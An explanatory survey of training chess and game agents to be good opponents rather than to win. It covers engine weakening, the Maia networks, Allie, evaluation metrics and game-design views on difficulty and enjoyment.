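# Training game agents to be good opponents rather than to win

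## What makes a good opponent

Programmers have written game-playing programs for more than fifty years, nearly always to win. Less work has gone into training agents (programs that choose actions in a game) for other goals. Some researchers want an agent that moves the way people do. Others want one about as strong as whoever it faces, and game studios mostly want one that people enjoy playing against.

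Chess shows why it is useful to train agents to be good opponents rather than to win. A club player with an Elo rating of 1,500 (Elo is the usual measure of playing strength) has no hope of beating Stockfish, a free program and the most popular chess engine, at full strength. Its developers consider it almost impossible even to place the engine on the human rating scale, because a person would first have to win and draw a handful of games against it.

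When the player turns the strength down, a different problem appears. The engine still plays long stretches faultlessly, then makes a move that no club player would consider. In the forum thread *UCI chess engines with low ELO (<1700)*, Richard Hoffmann, who writes engines, complained that even on low settings Stockfish seems to play at 3,000-plus strength at random. In *How does stockfish level 2 work in lichess?*, Uri Blass described the opposite failure on the chess site Lichess, where a weak level missed a checkmate in one move against a beginner and went on to lose. Two forum posts are weak evidence, but they roughly match what one would expect from the way engines are weakened.

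### How to weaken an engine

An engine looks ahead using minimax search. It tries its own moves, the opponent's replies, and its replies to those, then scores the final positions on the assumption that each side picks the move that is best for itself. Search depth is measured in plies, where one ply is a single move by one side. The simplest way to weaken an engine is to reduce the depth, so that it misses what happens a few moves later.

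The other common way to weaken an engine is to add randomness to its choice of moves. Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains how the engine does this with its Skill Level setting, which runs from 0 to 20. The engine first finds at least four candidate moves. It then adds a random bonus to the scores of the slightly worse ones, with bigger bonuses at lower levels, and plays the candidate with the highest score. It makes this choice at a depth of one plus the skill level, so at level 0 it looks only one ply ahead. A user can also enter a target Elo, which the engine converts into a skill level.

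Lichess combines the two methods. Its weakest computer level uses a skill setting of −9, which a modified Stockfish allows, and searches to depth 5. Level 7 uses skill 15 at depth 13, and level 8 searches to depth 22 without any randomness in its choice of moves. Strength rises unevenly with the skill setting. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) rates ordinary Stockfish at about 1,320 on skill 0, about 2,204 on skill 5, which is already too strong for most club players, and at least 3,200 on skill 20.

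The engine's play is uneven because it picks randomly among four candidate moves. When all four are decent, the random choice barely weakens its play, and it still looks like a master. But if only one move avoids a loss, the engine at a low skill setting will sometimes choose one of the three losing moves.

Human error depends on the player's skill and the difficulty of the position together, a finding that *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) takes from earlier chess research. A 1,500-rated player almost never forgets to recapture a queen but often misses a quiet move that prepares a fork. The random bonus is unrelated to what a person would find hard, so the mistakes it causes differ from human ones.

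Cutting the depth does not produce human mistakes either. The University of Toronto CSSLab, which developed Maia, a chess program trained to predict human moves, ran depth-limited versions of Stockfish on positions from real games. These versions chose the human's move only 35 to 40% of the time, and even the one that looked a single move ahead predicted 1,900-rated players better than 1,100-rated ones. The group described the result as "regular Stockfish chess with a lot of noise mixed in". *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020), the research paper on the same project, concluded that the natural ways of varying an engine's strength cannot target a particular level of human skill. The CSSLab test varied depth and left out the random bonus, though it is hard to see why adding the bonus would produce more human mistakes.

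A quite different measure supports the same conclusion. In *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025) mapped which pieces attack, defend and control what at each point in a game, and added up the resulting "tension" over the whole game. Stockfish at search depths 1 to 5 kept up more tension than human players of the same estimated rating. Cerioli et al. call their conversion from depth to rating coarse, so the size of the gap means little.

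### Three aims

A good opponent might play like a person, match the strength of its human opponent, or be enjoyable or instructive to play against. These aims are easy to confuse, but they are separate and require different evidence. To test human likeness, researchers compare an agent's moves with recorded human moves, or ask people whether they can tell which player is the machine. The score over many games shows whether the two sides are equally strong. Measuring enjoyment requires asking players or tracking whether they come back, and measuring instruction requires checking whether they improve.

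Maia's developers trained nine versions of the chess engine, each on games between players in a narrow rating band. Each version is best at predicting the moves of players near its own band, but plays above that band. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing the 1,100 version to playing a committee of 1,100-rated players, whose idiosyncratic mistakes tend to average out.

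Another way to make a game closer is to play at odds, where a strong engine starts without a piece and then plays as well as it can. Leela Chess Zero's *A New Era for Odds Games* (2024), an account by the team behind the open-source engine Leela, reports that matches between humans and engines have been too one-sided to interest anybody for more than twenty years, except at odds. The team tuned Leela for odds play on games against another engine that emulated strong human play. The handicaps are large. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first titled player with a blitz rating over 2,500 who could win a 30-game series against a bot that gives up its queen in return for a knight. An odds bot can bring the score near even without blundering on purpose, but it was not designed to move like a person.

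### How an agent chooses its moves

The committee effect is easier to explain using an agent's policy, which gives the probability that the agent will choose each possible action in each situation. Suppose that in some position 40% of 1,100-rated players find the sound move, while the other 60% are spread across a dozen different mistakes. A policy can match those proportions exactly. An agent that draws its move at random from that policy will err as often as the players do, but one that always plays the most probable move will never err in that position.

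Maia was trained by imitation learning, in which a policy learns to reproduce the actions recorded in human games. The main alternative is self-play, in which an agent improves by playing against copies of itself. AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi, learned by self-play. It did not train on human games, so nothing in its training pushed it to play like humans or make their typical mistakes.

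AlphaZero's neural network produces two things for any position: a set of move probabilities, which is a policy, and a value, which is an estimate of how the game will end from there. The rule that gives such an estimate is a value function. Both feed into Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a way of looking ahead that spends most of its effort on promising lines. In its basic form MCTS repeats four steps:

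1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising branches down to the edge of what the search has explored.
2. Add one untried move there.
3. Play random moves to the end of the game and score the result.
4. Carry that score back up the path, which changes the branches that look promising in the next round.

AlphaZero uses its value estimate in place of the random playout. After thousands of rounds the agent plays the move with the best record.

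The score in step 3 is usually 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but the designer can choose a different score. *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment* (Cutting, Deterding and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent for a small board game whose search gave the highest reward to endings with a score margin close to a chosen target. With the target set to zero, the opponent played for a draw instead of a win.

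### Ratings and expected scores

Strength needs a number, and in chess that number is the Elo rating. A win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. If the opponent's rating is d points above the player's, the player's expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

With d = 200 this gives 1/(1 + 3.16), or about 0.24, so the weaker player should score about 24 points in 100 games. With equal ratings the expected score is 0.5. The top Elo setting for reduced-strength Stockfish is 3190, which is above the world champion's rating, according to *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026). If that setting is taken at face value, the 1,500-rated club player has an expected score of 0.00006, or one point in about 17,000 games.

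The formula can also convert match results into a rating difference. In an example from the Stockfish developers, one side wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. It scores 58.5 out of 100, which corresponds to a rating difference of only about 60 points, even though it wins nearly ten times as often as its opponent.

Ratings have two weaknesses as a guide to making an even match. First, they hold only within a pool of opponents and under given conditions, such as the time allowed. The Elo figures for Stockfish's skill levels come from games between engines, so a setting of 1,320 doesn't guarantee an even game with a person rated 1,320. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* treats Stockfish's Elo settings only as labels for an ordering. Second, a rating is an average, so an engine can have the right rating for an opponent even if it plays thirty flawless moves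 and then gives away its queen.

### Losing well

Video game designers approached the problem differently because they rarely needed a machine that could beat the player. John Laird and Sugih Jamin taught at the University of Michigan that the player "is, after all, supposed to win". Their lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Computer Games*, include eleven rules from Lars Lidén, who wrote for game programmers in 2004 about making intentional mistakes, which he called artificial stupidity.

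Many of the rules concern shooting games. An enemy should miss with its first shot, so that the player has a second to react. Its aim should be terrible, so that the air fills with gunfire without much harm to the player; *Half-Life* spread its enemies' shots by as much as 40 degrees. When a crowd of enemies surrounds the player, only a couple should attack while the rest reload or look busy. Enemies should attack hard until the player is almost dead, then ease off, which comes close to tricking the player into feeling that the victory was earned. Lidén also wanted designers to plan an enemy's weaknesses, arguing that an unplanned mistake reminds players that they are fighting a computer program.

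That last rule addresses the same problem that people complain about in weakened chess engines, but in another genre. In Game AI Pro (2013), Dill used "artificial stupidity" to mean an action that looks obviously wrong, which he said to avoid at all costs. He and Lidén use the phrase in opposite senses, but they agree that a mistake has to make sense to the person watching it.

What makes sense to a player can be hard to guess. Isegoria's *The AI's Too Good* (2009) quotes Mick West, who later wrote about "intelligent mistakes" in game AI, on his first commercial game, a snooker simulation. His program potted the most valuable ball it could, and for the easy mode he added a random error to the angle of the shot. The client kept complaining that the computer was too good, and West kept misunderstanding the complaint until the client visited and showed him. The client was happy with the missed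 shots but objected to the computer's positional play, which left the white ball in a convenient place for the next shot.

West's program had no positional play. It never calculated where the white ball would stop, and the client had read a plan into an accident.

Players did not object to the random error itself, although it works much like Stockfish's random bonus. This is probably because people often miss snooker shots by small angles, so noise in the aim resembles human error, unlike noise in the choice of a chess move.

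In *Beyond Adversarial*, Roberts, Riedl and Isbell generalized the designers' habit into an objective for all game AI. They proposed that it should try to improve the human player's experience, with winning as only one goal among others. This objective doesn't specify what makes an experience better.

### Flow

The usual view is that a good opponent offers a challenge that fits the player's skill. This idea comes from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's theory of flow, his name for absorbed and enjoyable engagement in a task. A task far below a person's skill is boring and one far above it is frustrating, so enjoyment should peak somewhere in between. Work on balanced opponents uses similar reasoning. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026) say in *Minibal* that too strong an opponent discourages learners and too weak a one keeps them from gaining skill.

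The idea that players most enjoy an evenly balanced game is plausible but vague. Csikszentmihalyi put the enjoyable region near a "50/50 balance", but Cutting and colleagues object that he never specified what the two halves are. They could be wins and losses, or the odds as the player perceives them. Most studies have asked players to rate the balance themselves, which is nearly circular, since hardly anyone would call a "too hard" game the more enjoyable one. Cutting and colleagues found only five earlier studies that measured balance objectively for each person and measured enjoyment or engagement separately, and the results disagree. Online chess players enjoyed games most when the material on the board was nearly even. Players of a maths game kept going longer the easier it was. Children learning to read were equally engaged at 60% and 80% success.

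Larger datasets give some support to flow theory. *Leveling up fun* used three sets of player votes, covering a puzzle game, a racing game and a platform game. Players preferred levels of intermediate difficulty and levels about as hard as they had expected. Achievement also mattered to them.

Matching opponents to players' skill has worked less well than matching levels. Cutting and colleagues set their board-game program to lose clearly, draw or win clearly against 311 players. It came close to the intended margins, but neither enjoyment nor willingness to play again differed significantly between the groups. In a follow-up with 309 players, *Objective difficulty-skill balance impacts perceived balance but not behaviour* (Deterding and Cutting, 2023) found that players perceived the drawing opponent as the most balanced, but this made no difference to how they behaved. Both experiments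 were short, with two full matches per player in the first and five in the second, so they don't show whether a well-matched opponent matters more to someone who plays it for months.

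## Maia, a chess program trained to predict human moves

Maia's developers wanted a program that plays like a person of a given strength. In Microsoft's *The human side of AI for chess*, the team measured this by how likely the engine is to play the move that the human played in a given position from a real game. Researchers take a model's top choice in each of many recorded positions, and the share of those choices that match the human's move is the model's move-matching accuracy.

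### Nine networks, one per rating band

In 2020 the team sorted Lichess games into bands 100 rating points wide, from 1,100 to 1,900, and kept only games between players in the same band. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* describes a test set of 10,000 games, or about 500,000 positions, for each band. The team left out the first ten plies of each game, which players have often memorized, and every move made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock.

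A good imitator of 1,300-rated players should predict those players best and do worse on anyone weaker or stronger. No existing engine did this. Stockfish matched at most 41% of moves, and it predicted strong players better than weak ones at every search depth. Its deepest search gave the best predictions even for weak players, though at that depth it plays far better than they do. Leela, which learned by self-play, matched 46% at its strongest, but each version's accuracy hardly changed with the players' level. One version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1,100, 1,500 or 1,900.

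Maia used the same kind of network as AlphaZero but learned from human games. The developers trained nine copies, one for each rating band, on 12 million games each. The policy learned to predict the next human move, and the value function learned to predict who would win. Twelve million games is plenty, since Leela goes from random moves to superhuman strength on that many.

The developers also removed the search, so Maia runs its network once and plays the most probable move. Adding ten rounds of MCTS lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because search finds good moves that people at these levels overlook. Giving the network the previous twelve plies raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

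The nine Maia networks' best accuracies at predicting human moves ranged from 50.8% for the 1,100 version to 52.9% for the 1,900 version. Each was most accurate for players rated close to its own band, usually one band above it. The worst pairing, the 1,900 version predicting 1,100-rated players, still matched 46% of moves, the same as Leela's best. Any two networks predicted the same move in at least 65% of positions, so the difference between a weak club player and a decent one shows up in a minority of moves.

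### Maia-2, one network for all ratings

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Maia-2* that because the nine networks were trained separately, they may predict that players at one level will handle a position correctly, players at the next level will blunder, and players one level higher will get it right again. People seldom improve that way. The networks also did not account for the opponent's rating, because each was trained only on games between players at the same level.

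Maia-2 is a single network that receives both players' ratings. For each rating band it learns an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for players of that level. It then processes a position in three steps:

1. A network like Maia's turns the board into a stack of 8-by-8 maps, each marking where some learned pattern occurs.
2. An attention layer sets how much each map draws on the others. The two players' embeddings shift these weights, so the same position is processed differently for a 1,200-rated player and a 1,900-rated one.
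3. Separate outputs predict the move, the result and some simple facts about the move, such as which piece goes where and whether it gives check.

Tang and colleagues retrained the network with parts removed, a procedure called ablation, to measure what each part contributed. Trained on the same data as Maia, the full design reached 52.74% accuracy. Accuracy dropped to 51.75% without the attention layer and to 52.09% without the extra facts. Trained on its full set of 169 million games, Maia-2 reached 53.25% on the 2020 test positions, compared with 51.39% for the best single Maia network. Tang and colleagues attribute about three quarters of that gain to the design and the rest to the additional games.

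Maia-2's gain of two percentage points is modest, but its improvement in consistency is larger. Its probability for the correct move rises steadily with the player's rating in 27% of positions, compared with only 1% for the nine separate networks. Changing the rating of the player to move alters the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating alters it in up to 6%.

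The team dropped the move history, which turned out to be a bad choice. They reasoned that the current position contains everything relevant to the rest of the game and that any effect of earlier moves on people was "anecdotally small".

### Maia-3, with squares as tokens

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, May 2026) replaced Maia's earlier network with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. A transformer works on a set of tokens, each with its own list of numbers, and uses attention to let every token draw on all the others. In Maia-3, the new version, the tokens are the 64 squares of the board rather than the pieces of words a language model uses.

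A transformer also needs information about how its tokens are arranged. Language models mostly use the distance between two words. Distance suits chess poorly because a bishop can travel between opposite corners, the squares farthest apart, in a single move. Maia-3 uses the whole position to compute an adjustment for every pair of squares. In a small version of the network, this raised accuracy to 55.4%, from about 54.7% with the usual methods.

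Maia-3 restores the game history that Maia-2 left out. Each square's token records what stood there in the current position and in the seven before it. The small version's accuracy was 54.0% without those earlier positions and 55.4% with them, and going back 31 positions didn't improve it further. The gain was largest for weak players. Monroe and colleagues suggest that this is because earlier moves reveal something about the player, and weak players vary more.

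Ratings no longer come in bands either. Maia-3 learns one embedding for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5,000, and mixes them in proportion. For a player rated k,

e(k) = ((5000 − k)/5000) × e(weak) + (k/5000) × e(strong)

The embedding for a 1,500-rated player is a blend of 70% of the weak embedding and 30% of the strong one. Neighbouring ratings therefore get almost identical embeddings, even across the edge of a band. According to the project's site, Maia Chess, the current network can target any rating from 600 to 2,600.

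Monroe and colleagues compared the three generations on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games. The developers of Allie, another chess program trained on human games, built this test set. It leaves out the first ten moves of each game and everything after a player first drops below 30 seconds on the clock.

| Model | Moves matched | Parameters (learned numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest band | 51.6% | 92 million |
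| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Allie | 55.7% | 355 million |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Maia-3, small | 55.4% | 5 million |
| Maia-3, medium | 56.6% | 23 million |
| Maia-3, large | 57.1% | 79 million |

GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, beat Maia-2. It had access to the earlier moves of the game, which probably helped.

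The comparison is a bit unfair to the older programs. Maia-2 trained only on rapid games, which allow more time than blitz, and a rapid rating of 1,800 on Lichess indicates a weaker player than a blitz rating of 1,800. The table's source also lists Maia as using no move history, although the 2020 version used twelve plies. If the testers gave it only the current board, its score of 51.6% is too low. But Maia-3's lead over Maia-2 is real. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) tested both on rapid games, where Maia-2 should have the advantage. For players rated 1,500 to 1,800, the medium Maia-3 still scored 54.6% to Maia-2's 51.3%.

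The new architecture can imitate people or play far better than they do, depending on the moves it learns from. Monroe and colleagues also put it into Leela, where it learned from engine games and made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger. Leela went on to beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

### Mistakes that average away

For weak and intermediate players, accuracy levels off at around 50%, and a bigger network barely helps. Monroe and colleagues attribute this to the players' inconsistency, which they say would prevent any model from predicting their moves much better. A model that predicts 57% of moves therefore isn't necessarily wrong about how people play in the other 43% of positions.

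Suppose that in some position 60% of players find the right move and 10% play each of four different blunders. A model that always plays the most common move matches 60% of the players' moves, the highest rate possible, and never blunders there. A model that instead picks its move at random, in the same proportions as the players, agrees with a randomly chosen player on the right move 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and on each blunder 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, for a total of 40%. This second model blunders 40% of the time, as often as the players do.

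Move-matching accuracy is therefore higher for the model that plays less like the population. The effect on strength can be large. In a game with ten such positions, a player who gets each one right 60% of the time has a 0.6% chance of avoiding a blunder in all ten, while the top-move model always does.

This is the arithmetic behind Anderson and colleagues' "committee" comparison. The project's code page, *maia chess*, says that the models make the average move of a player at their rating. "Most common move" would be more accurate, because two different blunders can't be averaged.

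A number called the temperature, T, lets the program play somewhere between always choosing the top move and copying the proportions exactly. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as T approaches 0 the top move's probability approaches 1. With T = 0.5 in the example, 0.6 becomes 0.36 and each 0.1 becomes 0.01, which after rescaling gives 90% for the right move and 2.5% for each blunder. This lowers the total blunder rate from 40% to 10% without any change to the model.

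In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved that low-temperature sampling can make an imitator perform better than the people it learned from. They also trained a transformer on chess games and showed that it could sometimes outperform every player in its training data.

A model that always plays the move it predicts as most likely avoids mistakes that vary from player to player but repeats the common ones. If 60% of players in its rating band fall into the same trap, the model falls into it every time. It may therefore be stronger than the players it imitates and also easier to catch with a well-known trick.

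### Scoring the probabilities

Log-likelihood avoids the problem with accuracy. For each position, take the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the move the human actually played, then average over all positions. A model that gave every human move a probability of 1 would score 0, and real models score below that. Here are three models of the position in the example:

| Model | Right move | Each blunder | Top-move accuracy | Average probability of the human's move | Average log-likelihood |
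|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as the players | 60% | 10% | 60% | 40% | −1.23 |
| Sharpened with T = 0.5 | 90% | 2.5% | 60% | 55% | −1.54 |
| Certain of the right move | 100% | 0% | 60% | 60% | minus infinity |

All three models have the same top choice, so they have the same accuracy. *UniMaia* (2026), which describes a chess model that users steer with written instructions, also reports the average probability of the human's move. As the table shows, this measure gives the overconfident models higher scores. Log-likelihood is the only one of the three measures that ranks the model with the players' own proportions highest. In general, average log-likelihood is highest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

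Maia and its successors are trained on the negative of this quantity. However, researchers have usually ranked the finished models by accuracy, and bots usually play the move the network rates most likely. As a result, much of what the network learned about human error does not show in the moves they play.

Some papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of minus the average log-likelihood. It gives the number of equally likely moves that would leave the model just as uncertain. The top row of the table has a perplexity of 3.4. Tang and colleagues measured 4.07 for the newer Maia-2, an improvement on 4.67 for the best of the nine Maia networks.

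A program can predict human moves well on average and still predict blunders poorly. Maia's developers tried using their move-predicting networks to forecast when a player was about to blunder, meaning to make a move that lowers their chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. A network trained only for this task did far better. Given the position, both players' ratings, the clock and Stockfish's evaluation, it was right 71.7% of the time on a test set in which half the moves were blunders.

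### Move history and the clock

None of the Maia networks takes the clock into account. *Otter* (Kumar S, August 2026) describes a network that uses the time control, the time remaining and a longer history, covering the last 20 moves. The network has 15.3 million parameters and trained for a month on a single graphics card.

In the ablations, a version with only the board and the ratings matched 47.61% of moves. Adding the history raised this to 52.85%, and adding the clock to 55.23%. These figures come from a separate test set of 1.1 million rapid positions, spread evenly over eleven rating bands and including the opening moves, so they can't be compared with Maia-3's 57.1%. Kumar S compares them with Maia-2's published 53.25%, although that figure also comes from other positions.

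Otter's gains from move history look too large. History added more than 5 points for Otter, compared with about 3 for Maia and 1.4 for the small Maia-3. In the first five moves by each side, the full version of Otter beat the stripped-down one by 12.6 points, although the earlier moves can nearly always be worked out from the board at that stage. The stripped-down version was probably a weak predictor, since it scored well below Maia-2, which uses the same information. A better network may have been able to get part of what the history added from the board alone.

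Kumar S also reports that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders, and attributes this to training on human games, where blunders are too rare to carry much weight. Their rarity explains why Otter seldom ranks a blunder as the most likely move. It doesn't show that the probabilities are wrong, because training on log-likelihood doesn't reward a network for giving a rare move less than its true probability. Checking the probabilities requires sampling moves from the policy and counting the blunders.

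In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two networks on Maia-3's medium design, identical except that one received clock information: the time control, both players' remaining time and how long the last eight plies took. The clock information raised accuracy by 0.73 points overall and by 2.45 points when players had less than 5% of their time left.

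Blunder rates show the clock's effect more clearly. With under 5% of the time left, people blundered in 11.6% of positions. The network with the clock, sampling its moves at T = 1, blundered in 11.4%, and the network without it in 9.5%. Dziwniel and Lu then gave the clock-reading network the same boards with false readings that showed plenty of time, and its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. Because the boards were the same, the network must have been responding to the clock and not merely to harder positions that coincide with time trouble.

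A network trained without clock times has to learn a single average of relaxed and hurried play. In measurements, such a network played slightly worse than people who had plenty of time and noticeably better than people in a time scramble. Maia's developers also removed time scrambles from the training games, which further limits how well the networks can imitate hurried play. A player in time trouble against a Maia bot faces an opponent whose moves are unaffected by the clock, at the stage when blitz games are often decided.

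Timing can also reveal that a player is a bot. In those last seconds, people took an average of 1.2 seconds per move. The network with the clock as an input predicted 1.3 seconds, while the one without it predicted 3.1.

### Calculation among the strongest players

Search made Maia worse at predicting club players. By the time of Maia-3, researchers had a method for making search slightly helpful, piKL, which ties the search to the human policy. Carlson took another route with Matilda, a program aimed at players rated above 2,500. It works like this:

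1. The medium Maia-3 proposes its 16 most probable moves. These include the move actually played in at least 99.7% of cases.
2. Stockfish searches those 16 moves and scores each one.
3. A small network compares Maia-3's probabilities with Stockfish's scores and moves each candidate's probability up or down.

Before training, the small network makes no adjustments, so Matilda starts out identical to Maia-3 and any difference comes from what the network learns. The network is trained to maximize the log-likelihood of human moves, so Stockfish's evaluations affect Matilda's predictions only to the extent that they help predict what people play.

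On blitz games by players rated over 3,000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%, and the average log-likelihood moved 18.5% closer to zero. Below 2,800, log-likelihood improved by less than 1%. Carlson also trained twin versions for players above 2,800, one with the engine scores and one without. The version without them improved on Maia-3 by only about half a percent, so the extra training games do not explain the result.

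Some of these players may have been engines. Before filtering, between 76% and 98% of the data above 3,000 came from declared bots or from accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson removed all these accounts from training and testing, which left 105 people in the top group. Undetected cheats may remain, and they would make engine scores look more useful than they are. A test in Go makes cheating less likely to be the main explanation. Engine evidence improved predictions of professional games from 2014–15, largely before strong Go programs existed, about as much as it did for games from 2025. It made no difference to predictions of amateur games.

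The engine scores improved predictions by far the most when Maia-3's top-ranked move lost at least a pawn's worth of advantage and the human played Stockfish's first choice instead. This is what one would expect if strong players were calculating. When the human played a move other than Stockfish's first choice, the scores made the predictions a few percent worse. Grandmasters find the engine's move often enough for the scores to improve predictions overall. Club players do not, which fits what happened when Maia's developers added search.

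### Single players and their styles

A rating band includes people who play quite differently. In 2021 McIlroy-Young and colleagues, from the Maia team, showed how distinct individual players are by using stylometry, which identifies people from their style and had mostly been used on writing. Their network condenses a player's games into a list of numbers and recognizes the player from it. According to Monroe and colleagues, a few games are enough to do this reliably.

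Identifying a player from their games is easier than predicting their moves. In 2022 the same researchers trained Maia further on the games of one person at a time. Carlson puts the gain in prediction accuracy at 4 to 5 percentage points for players with at least 5,000 recorded games. With about 1,000 games the method failed, and ordinary Maia often predicted the player's moves better.

Hardly anyone has played 5,000 games, so a later system, Maia4All, was designed to need far fewer. According to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026), it first learns embeddings for a pool of prototype players with about 2,500 games each. It then matches a newcomer to the prototypes to get a starting embedding, and adjusts that embedding using as few as 20 of the newcomer's games.

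Matilda also has an optional list of 32 numbers for each player, which starts to help after about 60 moves, or roughly two games. For players above 2,500, it improved the log-likelihood slightly and left the accuracy at 62.8%. Carlson concludes that style is a preference among reasonable moves. This fits the results, because if someone plays one of two good moves 45% of the time and others play it 35% of the time, the model's top choice stays the same. Much of the benefit came in the opening, where people have favourite lines, and it disappeared when players had less than ten seconds left. The benefit was also greater for weaker players, who have more ways of playing a position at their level.

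Accuracy can miss these differences entirely. Sogliuzzo and colleagues think it is the wrong measure of style, because the same person may choose a different move in the same position on another day, and accuracy counts that variation as an error. They fitted Maia-2 to sixteen famous players, eight of them world champions, by learning one new embedding for each and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 45.5%.

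They then compared whole distributions of moves. Their method describes each move by the board before and after it, reduces that to a point on a flat map, and compares how often the player's and the model's moves land in each cell of a 15-by-15 grid. A score of 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Two samples of the same player's games scored 0.046 on average, and the fitted Maia-2 scored 0.141 against the player. Adding a short MCTS search lowered the score to 0.101, which looks like better imitation, but accuracy fell sharply to 26.3%.

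A model that plays the champion's move about a quarter of the time is unlikely to have captured the champion's style better than one that plays it nearly half the time. Sogliuzzo and colleagues concede that the search may just be smoothing the distribution. They also took only Maia-2's top move in each position, which discards the variety they wanted to measure. Sampling moves from its policy would have been a fairer test.

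## Allie, a chess program that matches its opponent's strength

Maia's developers trained it to predict moves, and any even score against its opponents was a by-product. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025) aimed for both in *Human-Aligned Chess With a Bit of Search*. Their program, Allie, is meant to score about 50% against players of any strength while choosing moves, spending time on them and resigning as a person would.

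### Games as sequences of moves

Maia takes a board as its input, while Allie takes the list of moves played so far. Each move is a token, as words are in a language model, and there are 1,968 possible moves, one for each pair of starting and ending squares that a piece could use. Without the board as input, the network has to infer where the pieces stand from the moves. It does this well enough that its top choice was legal in practically every position from human games and in 99.9% of positions from games of random moves. In random games where the king was in check, its top choice was legal 96.6% of the time.

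Two more tokens at the start give the players' ratings. Each is a blend of a weak and a strong token, as in the later Maia-3, but in Allie those tokens stand for ratings of 500 and 3,000.

Allie is a transformer with 355 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues started from the weights of GPT-2, an old language model from OpenAI, and trained it on 91 million blitz games that people played on Lichess in 2022. In blitz, each side usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. The team removed some of the weaker players' games so that every level appeared about equally often. Halving the training data lowered move-matching accuracy by 1.0 percentage points, while doubling the network's size raised it by only 0.3, so more data would probably help more than a bigger network.

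For each position the network produces three outputs:

- a policy, which includes resignation as one more possible move
- the number of seconds a person would think before moving
- a value from −1 (Black wins) to 1 (White wins)

For each recorded move, training minimizes the sum of the move's negative log-likelihood, the squared error of the thinking time and the squared error of the value.

Allie's value function learns from the results of human games, so it estimates which of the two players will win, which can differ from who would win with perfect play. In one opening position, Black had a knight for two pawns, and Stockfish gave Black a 77% chance of winning. Allie gave White 79%. Black needed a series of precise moves, didn't find them, and lost within five moves. That example is hand-picked, but Allie was also more accurate on average. In the middle of games between players within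 10 rating points of each other, it predicted the winner 65.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for Stockfish. Allie's value function is worse at positions that depend on a sacrifice or a forced checkmate. In one such position it favoured Black, but White could win by sacrificing the queen, and the human player found the move.

### Searching for as long as a person would think

Allie can play straight from its policy or add MCTS. In each round, the search works its way down from the current position by following the move a with the highest value of

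Q(a) + k × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value the search has found after that move, P(a) is the policy's probability for it, N(a) is the number of times the search has already tried it, and N is the total for all moves. The constant k sets the weight of the second term. A move that people seldom play has a low P(a), so the search seldom tries it unless its Q(a) turns out to be high. This keeps the search close to the human policy, as piKL also does.

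Engines like AlphaZero examine tens of thousands of positions or more before each move. Allie's search runs about 50 rounds on average, and in the adaptive version the number depends on the position:

rounds = c × predicted human thinking time, rounded down

Zhang and colleagues chose the constant c so that searches averaged 50 rounds. If the average predicted time were 4 seconds, c would be 12.5. A routine recapture with a predicted time of 1 second would get 12 rounds, and a decision predicted to take 20 seconds would get 250. Because the search is limited by rounds rather than by a timer, Allie doesn't play better on faster computers.

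Unlike Matilda, as Carlson points out, Allie never consults a strong engine. Its policy and value function both come from human games.

### Skill calibration error

To measure how evenly a program matches its opponents, Zhang and colleagues sorted the opponents into groups 200 rating points wide. For each group they worked out the program's performance rating, which is the rating that would predict the score it achieved. Turning the Elo formula around gives

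performance rating = average opponent rating + 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of the points that the program scored. Suppose an agent scores 60% against players who average 1,500. The last term is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70, so the agent performed like a player rated 1,570. The skill calibration error is the gap between the performance rating and the group's average rating, here about 70 points. An agent that scored 40% would have the same error, because the measure ignores the direction of the gap. (Zhang and colleagues used the International Chess Federation's conversion table, which gives nearly the same numbers as the formula.)

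### Games against people on Lichess

Over several weeks, four versions of Allie and the original Maia played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. Maia used whichever of its nine networks was closest to the opponent's rating. Allie without search sampled its moves from the policy for the opponent's rating. The fixed-search version ran 50 rounds of search for every move, and the adaptive version averaged 50. The fourth version, greedy, always played the most probable move under the policy for a 2,500-rated player, regardless of the opponent's rating.

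| Program | Mean error | Largest error | Performance against 1,100-rated players | Performance against 2,500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 336 | 1,251 | 2,138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 351 | 1,134 | 2,136 |
| Allie, greedy | 328 | 677 | 1,799 | 2,260 |
| Allie with fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1,180 | 2,318 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1,196 | 2,528 |

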